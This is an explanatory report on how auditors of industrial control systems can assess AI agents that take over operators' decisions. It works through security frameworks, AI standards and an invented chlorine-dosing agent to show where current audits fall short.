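# Auditing AI in industrial control systems: what changes when software takes over operators' decisions

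## The operator's decision, the control system and the audit

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment, power generation and chemical production. They are the main kind of operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or changes something physical. Operators run these processes from control rooms, where they watch readings, respond to alarms and adjust the plant as conditions change. Some plants and utilities have begun to give part of that work to artificial intelligence (AI) software, some of which can act on the process by itself.

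Auditors of control systems mostly check who has access, how the networks connect, how engineers configured the equipment, whether staff follow procedures and whether protective devices work. They leave the judgement about how to run the process to a qualified person, or to fixed logic that an engineer wrote down. Once an AI system makes that judgement, auditors need evidence about the judgement itself, which the usual audit takes for granted.

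### From the valve to the business network

The basic unit of a control system is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump, carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures again. Operators use a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI) to see the state of the process and enter new setpoints.

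Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint of an inner one. A person or program that writes the inner loop's setpoint therefore steers the process without operating a valve directly.

Engineers usually draw the whole system in layers, following the Purdue model. According to *What is the Purdue Model?*, Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University developed it in the early 1990s. The version now common in security work has six levels.

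| Level | What sits there | What an operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, motors | Whether to trust a reading; in manual mode, how far to open a valve |
| 1. Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and remote terminal units, which run the loops | Whether a loop runs in automatic or manual, and what setpoint it holds |
| 2. Local supervision | HMIs, alarm servers and supervisory software for one process | When to change a setpoint, start or stop equipment, or act on an alarm |
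| 3. Site supervision | Site-wide HMIs, management servers, historians (databases of past readings) | How to balance several processes; when to release equipment for maintenance |
| 4. Business network | Office computers and planning software at the site | Usually nothing: planners set demand and schedules |
| 5. Enterprise network | Company-wide servers | Nothing |

The supervisory software has two main forms. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) suits equipment spread over a wide area, such as a water distribution network, and a distributed control system suits a single site, such as a refinery or a treatment works.

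An operator works mostly at Levels 2 and 3, and the effects appear at Level 0. At a treatment works, for example, the operator sees the chlorine reading fall and types in a higher dose, and a PLC speeds up the dosing pump. Operators work more slowly than control loops, which repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes, and faster than business planning at Level 4, which runs over months, weeks and days according to the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*. According to NIST, controllers do the fast and regular work because people cannot reliably meet the timing that many processes need. NIST adds that complex systems need human operators to make sure that each control action suits the larger objectives, and it regards human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations.

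Versions of the model define the levels differently. Control Global's *ISA95 “Levels” for Enterprise Integration* (2008) puts the physical process at Level 0 and moves the sensors up to Level 1. Nasby (2019) points out that the original stopped at Level 4 because it did not account for external applications. An auditor who reads "Level 1" in a plant's documents should find out which version the plant used.

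A more serious limit is that the model assumes a strict hierarchy, which critics think cloud services and the demand for live plant data have ended. Mathezer's *The Purdue Model* explains that nobody intended it as a security model and that practitioners kept it because it shows where security measures can go. Mathezer thinks sorting equipment by function still helps, which seems right for auditing too, provided that nobody assumes the model shows how the equipment is actually connected. Software in a vendor's cloud can have a write path straight to a controller at Level 1, meaning a route by which its output changes a setpoint, a command or control logic.

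AI already has uses at every level. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, typically places predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data exported from the plant. Most of its lower-level examples detect faults or advise people. Those closest to acting on the process are at Level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state.

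### How an audit works

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and evaluates how far it meets the audit criteria. Audit criteria are requirements, which can come from a law, a contract, a standard or the organisation's own procedures. Audit evidence is any verifiable record, statement of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity.

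At a hypothetical water plant, the procedure requires a licensed operator to make every change to the chlorine dose. This requirement is the audit criterion, and the evidence is the log of changes and the register of licences. Operators change the dose every two hours, or 4,380 times a year, so the auditor draws a random sample of 40 changes and looks up who made each one. If an operator with a lapsed licence made any of them, the finding is a nonconformity. If all 40 are in order, the auditor can say that unlicensed changes are not common. However, a sample of 40 has only about a 4 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs once in a thousand changes.

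Much of an audit concerns safeguards, the measures that reduce a risk. Auditors call them "controls", which is confusing in a plant, where control means control of the process. A safeguard can fail because it was poorly designed or because people didn't carry it out properly, and auditors test for these separately. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' internal safeguards over financial reporting, auditors test design effectiveness by checking whether the safeguard would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. They test operating effectiveness by checking whether it worked as designed and whether the person performing it had that authority and competence.

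The US Government Accountability Office adds a step between these tests. Its *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* lets auditors also assess implementation, that is, whether the safeguard exists and is in use. To judge operating effectiveness, they check whether the safeguard was applied at the relevant times in the period, how consistently, and "by whom or by what means".

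The PCAOB ranks the usual audit tests by the strength of their evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the safeguard again and compares the result. Asking people is never enough on its own to show that a safeguard works. Re-performance is straightforward when the safeguard is a written rule, but it may not be when the safeguard is a large language model. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs.

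The financial standard applies to a control room only by analogy. The PCAOB generally expects an automated safeguard to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, as long as the general safeguards over the computer system are effective. It also lists complexity and the significance of the judgements involved among the factors that affect risk. A conventional automated check is usually simple and involves no judgement, so all these factors suggest lower risk. AI software that chooses a chlorine dose is automated but also exercises judgement, so the factors conflict, and an auditor who considers only the automation will test it too lightly. The question about authority and competence also has no obvious answer when no person performs the task.

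### Security audits, safety assessments, certificates and internal audits

People in industry use "audit" loosely for several kinds of examination. In a security audit, the auditor checks whether an unauthorised person could get into the control system or change it, and whether this would be detected. The criteria cover things such as accounts, networks, software versions and backups.

A functional safety assessment examines a plant's protection against physical accidents, usually its safety instrumented system. This is a separate system of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when it reaches a dangerous limit. Competent assessors judge whether the system reduces risk as much as the plant's hazard analysis requires. The main standard in the process industries is IEC 61511. The assessors may count operator error among the causes of an accident, but their task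 is to judge the protection against it.

"Certification" and "internal audit" are a different kind of label, because they describe who does the audit and what it produces. An organisation doing an internal audit examines itself, or has someone do so on its behalf, against criteria it may have chosen. In a certification audit, an independent body examines the organisation against a published standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. ISO also recognises audits by parties with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer. A utility's audit of its AI software supplier would be an example.

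The labels therefore overlap, and an internal audit can also be a security audit. An auditor should check which criteria any report or certificate covered. A company can hold a certificate for how it manages security even if no auditor has ever considered whether a dose of 1.8 milligrams per litre was right for the water that came in at three in the morning. That kind of question normally comes up after an incident, when investigators ask the operator on shift.

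### Decisions that software takes over

In this setting, an agent is software that uses a language model or another learned AI model to choose and start actions. A delegated decision is one that an operator used to make and that an agent now makes, or makes unless someone objects.

Agents work in three modes. In advisory mode, the agent recommends and a person acts. In approval mode, the agent acts after a person approves. In autonomous mode, the agent acts by itself, normally within an operating envelope, meaning written limits on the values it may set, how fast it may change them, and the plant states in which it may act. One agent can use different modes for different decisions, so whether the system is autonomous is usually too coarse a question for an auditor.

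Most industrial agents still leave the decision to an operator. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) describes deployments that monitor equipment and flag anomalies. In its typical example, an agent detects that failures follow the number of operating cycles better than elapsed time and recommends a new maintenance schedule; the operator reviews the evidence and decides. Krans and Idzikowski are engineers at an automation firm giving their opinion, and they present no survey. They also observe that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules about how those tools may interact with critical systems. An auditor may well find agents missing from management's list.

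Control systems have made choices automatically for decades, so the definition has to separate delegated decisions from older automation. The easiest case is fixed logic, such as a rule that stops a pump when the level in a tank reaches four metres. An engineer wrote the rule, and an auditor can read it and predict the result for any tank level.

A feedback loop is a little harder, because its output varies continuously with the process. The common form computes each correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. But the loop only moves the process toward a setpoint that someone has chosen.

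Model predictive control comes much closer to the line. Refineries have used it since around 1980. The controller holds a mathematical model of the process, and at each step it predicts how the readings will respond to possible moves over the next minutes or hours. It then picks the series of moves that minimises a cost, which in a simple version is

cost = Σ (predicted reading − target)² + λ Σ (change in setpoint)²

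subject to limits on every variable. The weight λ determines how strongly the controller avoids large moves. It carries out the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Often its output is a setpoint for a loop below, and in many plants it replaced adjustments that operators had made by hand.

Conventional predictive control already delegates a decision, in a loose sense, but engineers write down the objective, the limits and the process equations beforehand. An auditor can check whether the controller solved the problem they set, and an engineer can argue about whether it was the right problem. With a learned model, training sets the relation between readings and choices, and there may be no written statement of that relation to check a choice against.

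This boundary is not sharp. A predictive controller can use a neural network as its process model, so people write its objective but its predictions come from a trained network. CISA draws a similar line. It counts even traditional relay-style control logic as an AI technique, but concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents because they raise more complex safety and security questions.

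An advisory system whose advice the operator always follows is a harder test of the definition. Suppose software recommends a dose, the operator types it in, and after a year the log contains no departure from the recommendations. The operator could have refused at any time, and a competent operator receiving good advice would produce this log, but so would an operator who had stopped checking. If the operator had stopped checking, a wrong recommendation would reach the pump as surely as in autonomous mode. CISA warns of this kind of over-reliance, in which operators miss safety information because the AI missed it, and gradually lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

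The rate of agreement does not show which of these accounts is correct. Better evidence would be what the operator did when the advice was wrong, whether the operator checked other readings before typing, and whether there was time to do so. If that evidence shows that the operator would have let a bad recommendation through, the agent makes the decision unless someone objects, and the decision is delegated even though the system is advisory. The word "advisory" describes who operates the write path under the system's design, so it does not prove that human judgement sets the dose in operation.

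### The dosing agent, an invented example

The water plant from the sampling example can also illustrate a delegated decision. The plant, its agent and all the figures are invented. The plant must add enough chlorine to kill disease-causing organisms, but not so much that the water becomes unfit to drink.

Operators used to adjust the dose every two hours, or twelve times a day. The dosing agent now writes a new setpoint to the pump's controller every five minutes. It makes 288 decisions a day and 105,120 a year, 24 times as many as the operators made. The agent's operating envelope allows it to act by itself between 1.0 and 3.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), in steps of at most 0.1 mg/L. About six decisions a day fall outside those limits and go to an operator for approval, while the other 282 or so take effect without anyone's approval.

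A separate trip stops the dosing when the chlorine reading is high. Below that point, only the envelope limits what the agent does by itself, and the small steps it allows can add up quickly. The full range is twenty steps of 0.1 mg/L, so at one step every five minutes the agent can go from the bottom to the top in 100 minutes. That is less time than operators used to leave between adjustments.

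## What security and information-systems audits check

The hypothetical dosing agent makes 288 decisions a day, and a team of auditors could spend weeks at the plant without assessing any of them. Auditors of control systems mostly work from a few well-known frameworks, some covering a company's computing in general and others covering the security of industrial equipment. Most are voluntary, but one set is mandatory for North American power companies.

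### Frameworks for the whole company

COBIT is a framework for governing a company's information and technology, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. According to CIO Index's *What Is COBIT* (2026), the current version is still COBIT 2019, which has 40 governance and management objectives. Internal auditors or consultants usually pick the objectives that matter to the company and compare its practice with them. They collect policies, committee minutes, risk registers and charts of who is responsible for what. At the invented water plant, they would look for a record of the meeting at which managers approved the dosing agent, and for the name of the manager accountable for it.

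ISACA also publishes ITAF, a set of standards for the auditors themselves. According to ISACA's *ITAF Updates Reflect Evolving Emerging Technology Landscape*, anyone who holds its Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) qualification, which is unrelated to the US agency CISA, must follow them. The fifth edition replaced the 2020 one in February 2026. ISACA says it adds guidance on auditing AI and raises expectations for the oversight of automated systems. Carmichael, its lead developer, recalls in *Why ITAF 5 Matters* that most older reviews centred on servers, access and change management. She thinks the question has moved from whether the company followed the process to "Can we stand behind the outcome?"

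An IT auditor who asked that question about a chlorine dose would need help. The 2020 edition of ISACA's *IT Audit Framework (ITAF)* requires the audit team to be collectively competent for the job, and lets it use outside experts, such as a water treatment engineer, after assessing their qualifications and independence. The same edition also calls for criteria that are objective, measurable and widely recognised. Any of the frameworks in this section supplies a recognised criterion for approving a user account, but it is much harder to find one for how well a learned model should choose a dose, and without one the engineer can only give an opinion.

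Carmichael argues that auditors should stop relying on small samples where software can check every transaction. A short script could compare all 105,120 of the agent's yearly decisions with its operating envelope, and it would catch a rare breach that a sample of 40 would probably miss. The script would still miss a poor dose inside the envelope, because it has no rule for identifying one.

To be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, whose current edition dates from 2022, a company sets up a system for managing information security, assesses its risks and chooses safeguards, using the 93 listed in the standard's annex as a checklist. An independent certification body examines the documents, visits to see whether staff do what they describe, and returns every year during the three years the certificate lasts. Its auditors collect the risk assessment, the company's statement of which safeguards it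 applies and why, access lists, incident records and internal audit results. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a water utility's might include the billing office but leave out the treatment works.

Those 93 safeguards suit offices better than plants. The second edition of ISO/IEC 27019, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), adapts them to energy utilities and adds twelve more for areas such as control centres, remote sites, old equipment and emergency communication. It covers electricity, gas, oil and heat but not water, so the invented plant could only borrow individual safeguards from it.

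Judging by their titles, the safeguards closest to an operating decision, out of all 105, are those on documented operating procedures, training and the integrity of safety functions. ISO/IEC describes process control as automatic, with operating staff also able to intervene manually. The dosing agent does not fit either half of that description well, because it is automatic but makes the adjustments that staff used to make manually.

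### Frameworks for control systems

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Different parts apply to plant owners, to the firms that install and maintain systems, and to manufacturers. Owners use it for internal audits, customers audit suppliers against it, and certification bodies test products and the way manufacturers develop them. IoT Worlds lists the current parts for manufacturers as 62443-4-1 (2018) on secure development and 62443-4-2 (2019) on components, with a 2025 technical specification that gives evaluators a repeatable method for testing components. The technical requirements come under seven headings, called foundational requirements:

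- **Identification and authentication control.** The system establishes which person, program or device is connecting. Auditors review account lists and try to log in without valid credentials.
- **Use control.** Each account can do only what its role needs. Auditors compare permissions with roles.
- **System integrity.** Nobody can alter software, settings or messages unnoticed. Auditors compare installed files with approved copies.
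- **Data confidentiality.** Outsiders cannot read sensitive plant data. Auditors check encryption settings and storage.
- **Restricted data flow.** Traffic passes only between the parts of the network that the plant has allowed to communicate. Auditors read firewall rules and capture live traffic.
- **Timely response to events.** Staff learn of security violations and act on them. Auditors follow a past alert from the log to the response.
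- **Resource availability.** The system keeps running under overload or attack, and staff can restore it. Auditors ask for the results of the last restoration test.

The series also grades systems from security level 1, which should withstand accidental misuse, to level 4, which should withstand skilled attackers with large resources. An agent that picks a poor dose through its own approved account is not an attacker at any of these levels.

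The US equivalent is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82, now in Revision 3), which is guidance, and nobody issues a certificate for following it. Its "overlay" adapts NIST's general catalogue of safeguards to OT and sorts them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Internal auditors, consultants and government reviewers can use a baseline as their criteria and collect inventories, network diagrams, access records and recovery plans as evidence. Internal auditors seldom cover every site. In *Identifying and Measuring OT Security Risks Through Internal Audit*, Turner suggests choosing a sample of field sites, walking through each one and testing its safeguards.

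Many organisations still have trouble with the first item on the list, the inventory. The US Government Accountability Office reported in September 2026 that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met requirements to inventory their networked OT and similar devices, two years after the inventories were due, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. Even a complete device inventory could leave out an agent, since a plant can install one on a server it already owns.

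Revision 4 of the NIST guide has barely started. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST invited suggestions between 22 January and 23 February 2026, without publishing a draft. It listed artificial intelligence and machine learning among the technologies that might get new or expanded guidance, along with digital twins, cloud services and several others. SecurityWeek's *NIST Publishes Final Version of 800-82r3 OT Security Guide* dates the first draft of Revision 3 to April 2021, and the final version followed about two and a half years later. At that pace, a draft of Revision 4 published at the end of 2026 would become final around the middle of 2029. Auditors who want criteria for agents before then will need to use other sources.

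### The mandatory standards for the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and they become mandatory in the United States when FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security. A power company first classifies its systems by how badly their loss or misuse would affect the grid. It then has to meet requirements on staff access and training, network perimeters, physical security, configuration baselines, event logging, incident response, recovery and suppliers.

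Regional bodies such as ReliabilityFirst audit the companies, and a violation can lead to a fine. Each requirement in a NERC standard comes with a "measure" that describes acceptable evidence, so both sides know beforehand which documents the auditor will request. Companies prepare dated lists, signed approvals, screenshots and exports from their systems. The measures make these audits unusually predictable, but they also discourage auditors from pursuing matters that no requirement covers.

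The standards are in the middle of a long revision. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP March 2026 Update Letter* (2026) lists 1 April 2026 as the effective date of CIP-003-9, on security management. The regulator FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) to allow for virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. Compliance becomes mandatory in 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026). IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) lists 1 July 2028 for most of them in Ontario, Canada. FERC (2026) has also approved a later version, CIP-003-11, to strengthen protection for the lowest-impact class of systems.

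Virtualisation gives some idea of how auditors adapt to a new technology. In *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects compliance documents to differ significantly from current practice and advises companies to start preparing now. The drafting project behind the revised standards began in 2016, and compliance becomes mandatory in 2028. Virtualisation changes only where software runs, which is a smaller change than having software take over operators' decisions.

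### How auditors deal with the operator's judgement

These audits assess operators indirectly. Auditors check the things that make good judgement likely, such as qualifications, training, written procedures and shift logs. NERC's personnel standards, which sit alongside the CIP standards, are the clearest example. Their purpose, NERC told FERC in a petition, is to keep suitably trained and qualified people in positions that can affect the grid.

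NERC's *PER-003-2* requires a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, to fill its real-time operating positions with operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. The evidence is a list of those positions, a list of the operators assigned to them, and copies of their certificates. An auditor can check this evidence without reviewing any of the operators' decisions.

Training audits come somewhat closer to examining operators' judgement. NERC's *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training* requires a systematic training programme. When FERC approved an earlier version, it described three duties: setting up the programme, verifying that each operator can perform the tasks, and training every operator for emergencies. Verifying capability at least requires watching or testing the person who will make the decisions.

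The need for evidence can shape a requirement, as a change to the rules for power plant staff shows. Generator operators once had to be "familiar" with the purpose and limitations of the protection schemes in their area. Dahlgren says in *PER-006 and You* that many people thought this too vague to measure or enforce. Since April 2021, PER-006-1 has specified who must receive which training, so auditors can now check a training record. It is harder to prove from a file that staff understand the protection schemes, which is arguably more important.

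Auditors also check shift logs against procedures. For example, the auditor reads the procedure for changing a chlorine dose, picks some changes from the log, and checks that the operator took the required readings and noted a reason. If an entry looks odd, the auditor can ask the operator about it.

Each of these has a rough equivalent for an agent, but the equivalents prove less than they seem to. A certificate gives an employer some idea of how its holder will handle situations that were not in the exam, because examiners have long experience of how people who pass go on to perform. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its test results, which apply to one version of the software and the cases in the test. There is much less experience for judging how far those results carry over to other cases.

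Even "training" means something different for a learned model than for an operator. The model's training record would have to show which plant data it was trained on, and in particular which conditions were missing from those data, whereas an operator's record shows what someone taught the operator.

A procedure can tell an operator to call the supervisor if the water looks unusual, and leave the operator to judge what counts as unusual. Engineers writing an agent's operating envelope have to define "unusual" with measurements and limits, and the auditor has to judge whether they chose good ones. A decision record also has to replace the shift log, because auditors cannot question an agent the way they question an operator. A language model could explain a decision on request, but the explanation would be a new output rather than testimony about what happened at the time.

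NERC's rule for trainees lets somebody without a certificate work at an operating position if a certified operator stationed there supervises them directly and keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the tasks. A plant could treat its dosing agent as a permanent trainee and name a supervisor for it, but the agent makes 144 decisions in a twelve-hour shift, and about 141 of them take effect without anyone's approval. An operator's name on the roster would be evidence that somebody is accountable for those decisions, but not that anybody supervised them.

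### The dosing agent under the frameworks

The table applies one or two requirements from each framework to the invented plant. NERC's standards and ISO/IEC 27019 do not apply to water plants and appear here by analogy.

| Requirement | Evidence an auditor would accept today | Question about the decision left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| COBIT: managers govern significant uses of technology | Minutes approving the agent; a named manager who answers for it | Did the managers have good grounds for thinking that the agent doses well? |
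| ISO/IEC 27001: the company controls access rights | A signed approval for the agent's account; a recent review of its permissions | Were the doses set through this account the right ones? |
| ISO/IEC 27019: operating procedures are documented | A current, approved dosing procedure | What does the agent do in conditions that the procedure leaves to the operator's judgement? |
| IEC 62443: system integrity | A match between the installed model file and the approved one | Was the approved model any good? |
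| IEC 62443: restricted data flow | Firewall rules and a traffic capture showing that the agent can reach only the dosing pump's controller | Which of the permitted doses should it have sent? |
| NIST SP 800-82: staff can keep the plant running if a system fails | A plan for dosing by hand, and the report of a successful drill | Would anyone notice a bad dose in time to use the plan? |
| NERC CIP: people with access have security training | Training records and dated access approvals | Can these people tell a poor dose from a good one? |
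| NERC PER-003-2: qualified operators fill the operating positions | Lists of positions and operators; copies of certificates | Who judged the 282 or so doses a day that no operator approved? |

All the evidence in the middle column is worth having, because no amount of testing the original model would make the plant safe if an outsider could use the agent's account or replace its model file. The last column lists what remains to be checked after the plant has passed the audit.

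### How a clean audit can coexist with bad decisions

The argument that runs through these examples has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Security and information-systems audits test the conditions under which decisions take place: who may act, through which equipment, and under what procedure.
2. That was good enough in practice, because a qualified person or fixed logic supplied the judgement.
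3. When an agent takes over a decision, neither of them supplies the judgement any longer.
4. A plant can therefore pass all of these audits while its agent decides badly.

The first premise is largely right about the frameworks described here, though verifying operators' capability is a partial exception, and ITAF's new edition points towards outcomes. In *Innovating Audit for an Innovative World*, Scarpino, Grillaert and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about audits in general, arguing that traditional audits look backwards and that classic methods cannot evaluate the fairness or explainability of machine-learning models without specialist knowledge and AI-specific techniques. Their examples come mostly from fields such as hiring and lending, and their lead author runs a security and AI consultancy, so their argument is informed opinion, not evidence from control rooms.

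The second premise is the weakest. Certified operators also make bad decisions, and a plant could always pass its audit in the same month that an operator made one. But the plant had other reasons to trust the operator, who had passed an exam, had worked under experienced colleagues, and could explain a decision afterwards. Mistakes also varied from one operator to the next, so a bad habit usually lasted only for a shift. A fault in an agent can repeat every five minutes until someone notices it.

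The third premise also needs qualifying. Engineers still exercise some judgement when they set the limits of the operating envelope (1.0 to 3.0 mg/L), but the agent chooses within those limits.

Suppose heavy rain washes organic matter into the invented plant's source water, and the water uses up chlorine faster. Engineers trained the agent's model on data from two dry years, and the agent holds the dose at 1.2 mg/L when the water needs 2.4 mg/L. It makes 72 decisions in six hours. Every decision comes from the approved account and software version, travels over the permitted connection and stays within the envelope, and the logs are complete. An auditor checking each item in the table would find nothing wrong.

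Operators might notice the falling chlorine reading, and laboratory tests of the treated water could reveal the problem later, but neither check is part of the audits in the table. The example shows only that a system can pass an audit and still make bad decisions. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence from real plants, which the frameworks cannot provide.

### Whether older methods already cover agents

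Auditors have dealt with automation for decades, and a sceptic could reasonably say that an agent is just more automation. Regulators also know that automation can go wrong. According to FERC, the task force on a major blackout urged NERC to have grid operators and their supervisors trained to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". On the sceptic's view, auditors need better versions of their existing methods.

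Those methods work for fixed logic. If a rule stops a pump when a tank reaches four metres, testing it just below and just above that level shows nearly everything about how it will behave, as long as nobody changes it. Tests of a learned model do not generalise like this. If the model chooses a sensible dose at one combination of flow, temperature and water quality, there is some reason to expect sensible doses under similar conditions, but there is no written rule for working out how similar the conditions must be. The task force's remedy also relied on a trained person to notice when the automation misbehaved, so handing that person's work to an agent removes part of the remedy.

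The frameworks above also contain no instruction for auditors to judge whether the setpoints from model predictive control are good, so the gap is older than today's agents. Delegating decisions to a learned model widens it.

The other objection comes from Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, which develops the IEC 62443 series together with IEC. He says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following the series "should have little risk from embedded AI", because of its method of zones and conduits. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones, and allow communication between zones only over defined routes, called conduits. AI software inside a controller therefore can't reach anything that the plant has not explicitly permitted. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation similarly says in the same article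 that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity.

Guidance from five US government bodies also prioritizes defining zones and conduits, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*. The US National Security Agency has since recommended continuous verification of users, devices and communications in OT and noted that AI brings new risks there, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

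At the invented plant, engineers could go further than Reynolds's brief description. They could give the dosing agent its own zone, with a single conduit to the pump's controller, and install a firewall that rejects any dose outside 1.0 to 3.0 mg/L. The agent then couldn't send plant data to its vendor or access any other equipment, and outsiders would have trouble reaching it. This would reduce the risk considerably and limit the damage from a bad decision as well as from an attack.

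But the plant bought the agent to set doses, so the conduit has to let them through. A firewall can check a message's source, its destination and whether the number falls within a range, but not whether a dose of 1.2 mg/L that was right on Monday is still right after Tuesday's storm. Reynolds's answer is a good one for cybersecurity, which he was discussing in an article largely about where plant data goes and who can reach it. It does not cover the risk that an agent with exactly the right permissions makes a poor choice.

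Food Engineering also quotes Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure access to industrial systems. He would isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and have a person approve any change the tools recommend for critical infrastructure. Isolation alone would not check whether a recommendation is good, so the approval step returns that judgment to a person.

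## What AI standards, guidance and law add

Most of the security frameworks predate the agents now entering plants. The rules written for AI include guidance from cybersecurity agencies, an international standard that companies can be certified against, a NIST framework and an EU law. Nearly all of them concern how a company manages its AI rather than how an auditor should judge the AI's decisions, and only the EU law is binding. Its duties for AI in critical infrastructure start in December 2027, and it is uncertain whether they would cover the dosing agent.

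### Guidance from nine cybersecurity agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA, Australia's ACSC and seven partner agencies published joint guidance with four principles for owners of critical infrastructure. The principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use in OT is worthwhile, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

An auditor can turn some of this advice into criteria. The agencies tell owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing a more complex AI system. At the invented plant, the evidence would be a dated comparison of the dosing agent with a conventional controller. Owners should also know in which conditions the AI gives unreliable results, and set thresholds at which the plant goes back to ordinary automation. The agent's training data came from dry years, so an auditor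 would expect the owner to list heavy rain among those conditions.

CISA says that current international AI standards mostly suit AI in IT environments, and it leaves owners to work out how far those standards apply in a plant. AI decisions can be difficult to trace or explain, which complicates regulatory audits, but a regulator may still require an audit trail. CISA also calls it an open question whether today's tools for explaining models are adequate for OT. If a plant gives the auditor a generated explanation for every dose, the value of that evidence is therefore unknown.

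Its firmest advice is that plants almost certainly should not use "AI such as LLMs" to make safety decisions, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible falsehoods. It is unclear whether this covers the dosing agent, which runs on a model of plant data rather than a language model. Setting the dose is probably a safety decision, since CISA's examples of OT that can harm people include systems that deliver chemical agents.

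The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. About 282 doses a day without human approval are hard to reconcile with that advice, although the plant's engineers could reply that the operating envelope provides the limit.

According to its disclaimer, the guidance is voluntary. An auditor can therefore report a nonconformity with it only if the plant has adopted it, for example in its own policy or in a contract with the agent's supplier.

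### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. A company that wants a certificate sets up an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its AI. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) summarises the requirements as covering the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex to the standard lists AI safeguards for reference.

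A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates, including rules on their impartiality and their auditors' competence. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, as ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure* explains.

If the invented plant held a certificate, the auditor could conclude that its owner has a process for assessing AI risks, makes someone responsible for its AI, and reviews the results. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate's scope might leave out the treatment works. Even if the scope includes the works, the certifier may not have looked at the dosing agent, because certification auditors take samples. The certificate also does not show that the agent is safe or doses well. Surve and colleagues point out that the standard certifies the management system, not the deployed system.

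Auditors' competence is similarly limited. The ANSI article, by an OT security specialist, describes a skills gap in which plant engineers may know little about validating AI, while AI specialists may not know industrial safety standards. A certifier's auditor can be competent to judge a management system without being able to judge a chlorine dose. That is reasonable for a management audit, as long as nobody takes the certificate to cover more than the management system.

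### Getting more out of the same audit

Surve and colleagues propose a method, also called CEDAR-42001, that adds a diagnosis to the certifier's finding. They divide the standard into 159 questions. For each one, the assessor determines conformity in the usual way, then scores the practice from 0 to 4 on traceability, operationalisation, monitoring, improvement and integration across the system. The assessor also assigns the practice either to the company's governance or to one of seven technical layers, such as sensing or AI decision-making. Fixed rules convert the scores into a maturity level, compare it with a target that rises with the possible harm, and determine which action to recommend.

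Suppose the invented plant has a written plan for evaluating the agent, follows it, and reports each month how many doses stayed inside the envelope. An auditor could fairly find conformity. Under the new method, the plan might score 3 for traceability and operationalisation, but only 1 for monitoring, because nobody compares the doses with laboratory results, and 1 for improvement and integration. The method averages the last three scores to get a level of assurance, and the plant's average of 1 would be low because it is under 1.5. The plant would keep its finding of conformity, but its managers would also learn that they have little evidence about the agent's decisions.

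Surve and colleagues tried this on a fictional robot company whose records they wrote themselves. The company met 143 of the 159 requirements (89.9 per cent), but only 49 of those 143 practices (34.3 per cent) reached the high band. With other thresholds, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. The company had an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances, but it did not monitor how well its AI performed in service.

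These percentages depend on how the researchers wrote and scored the records, so they don't measure how common the problem is in real companies. The split of the questions is more useful, with 127 of the 159 under governance and only 32 across all seven technical layers. The scoring affects this split too, but the emphasis on governance is consistent with a standard about management.

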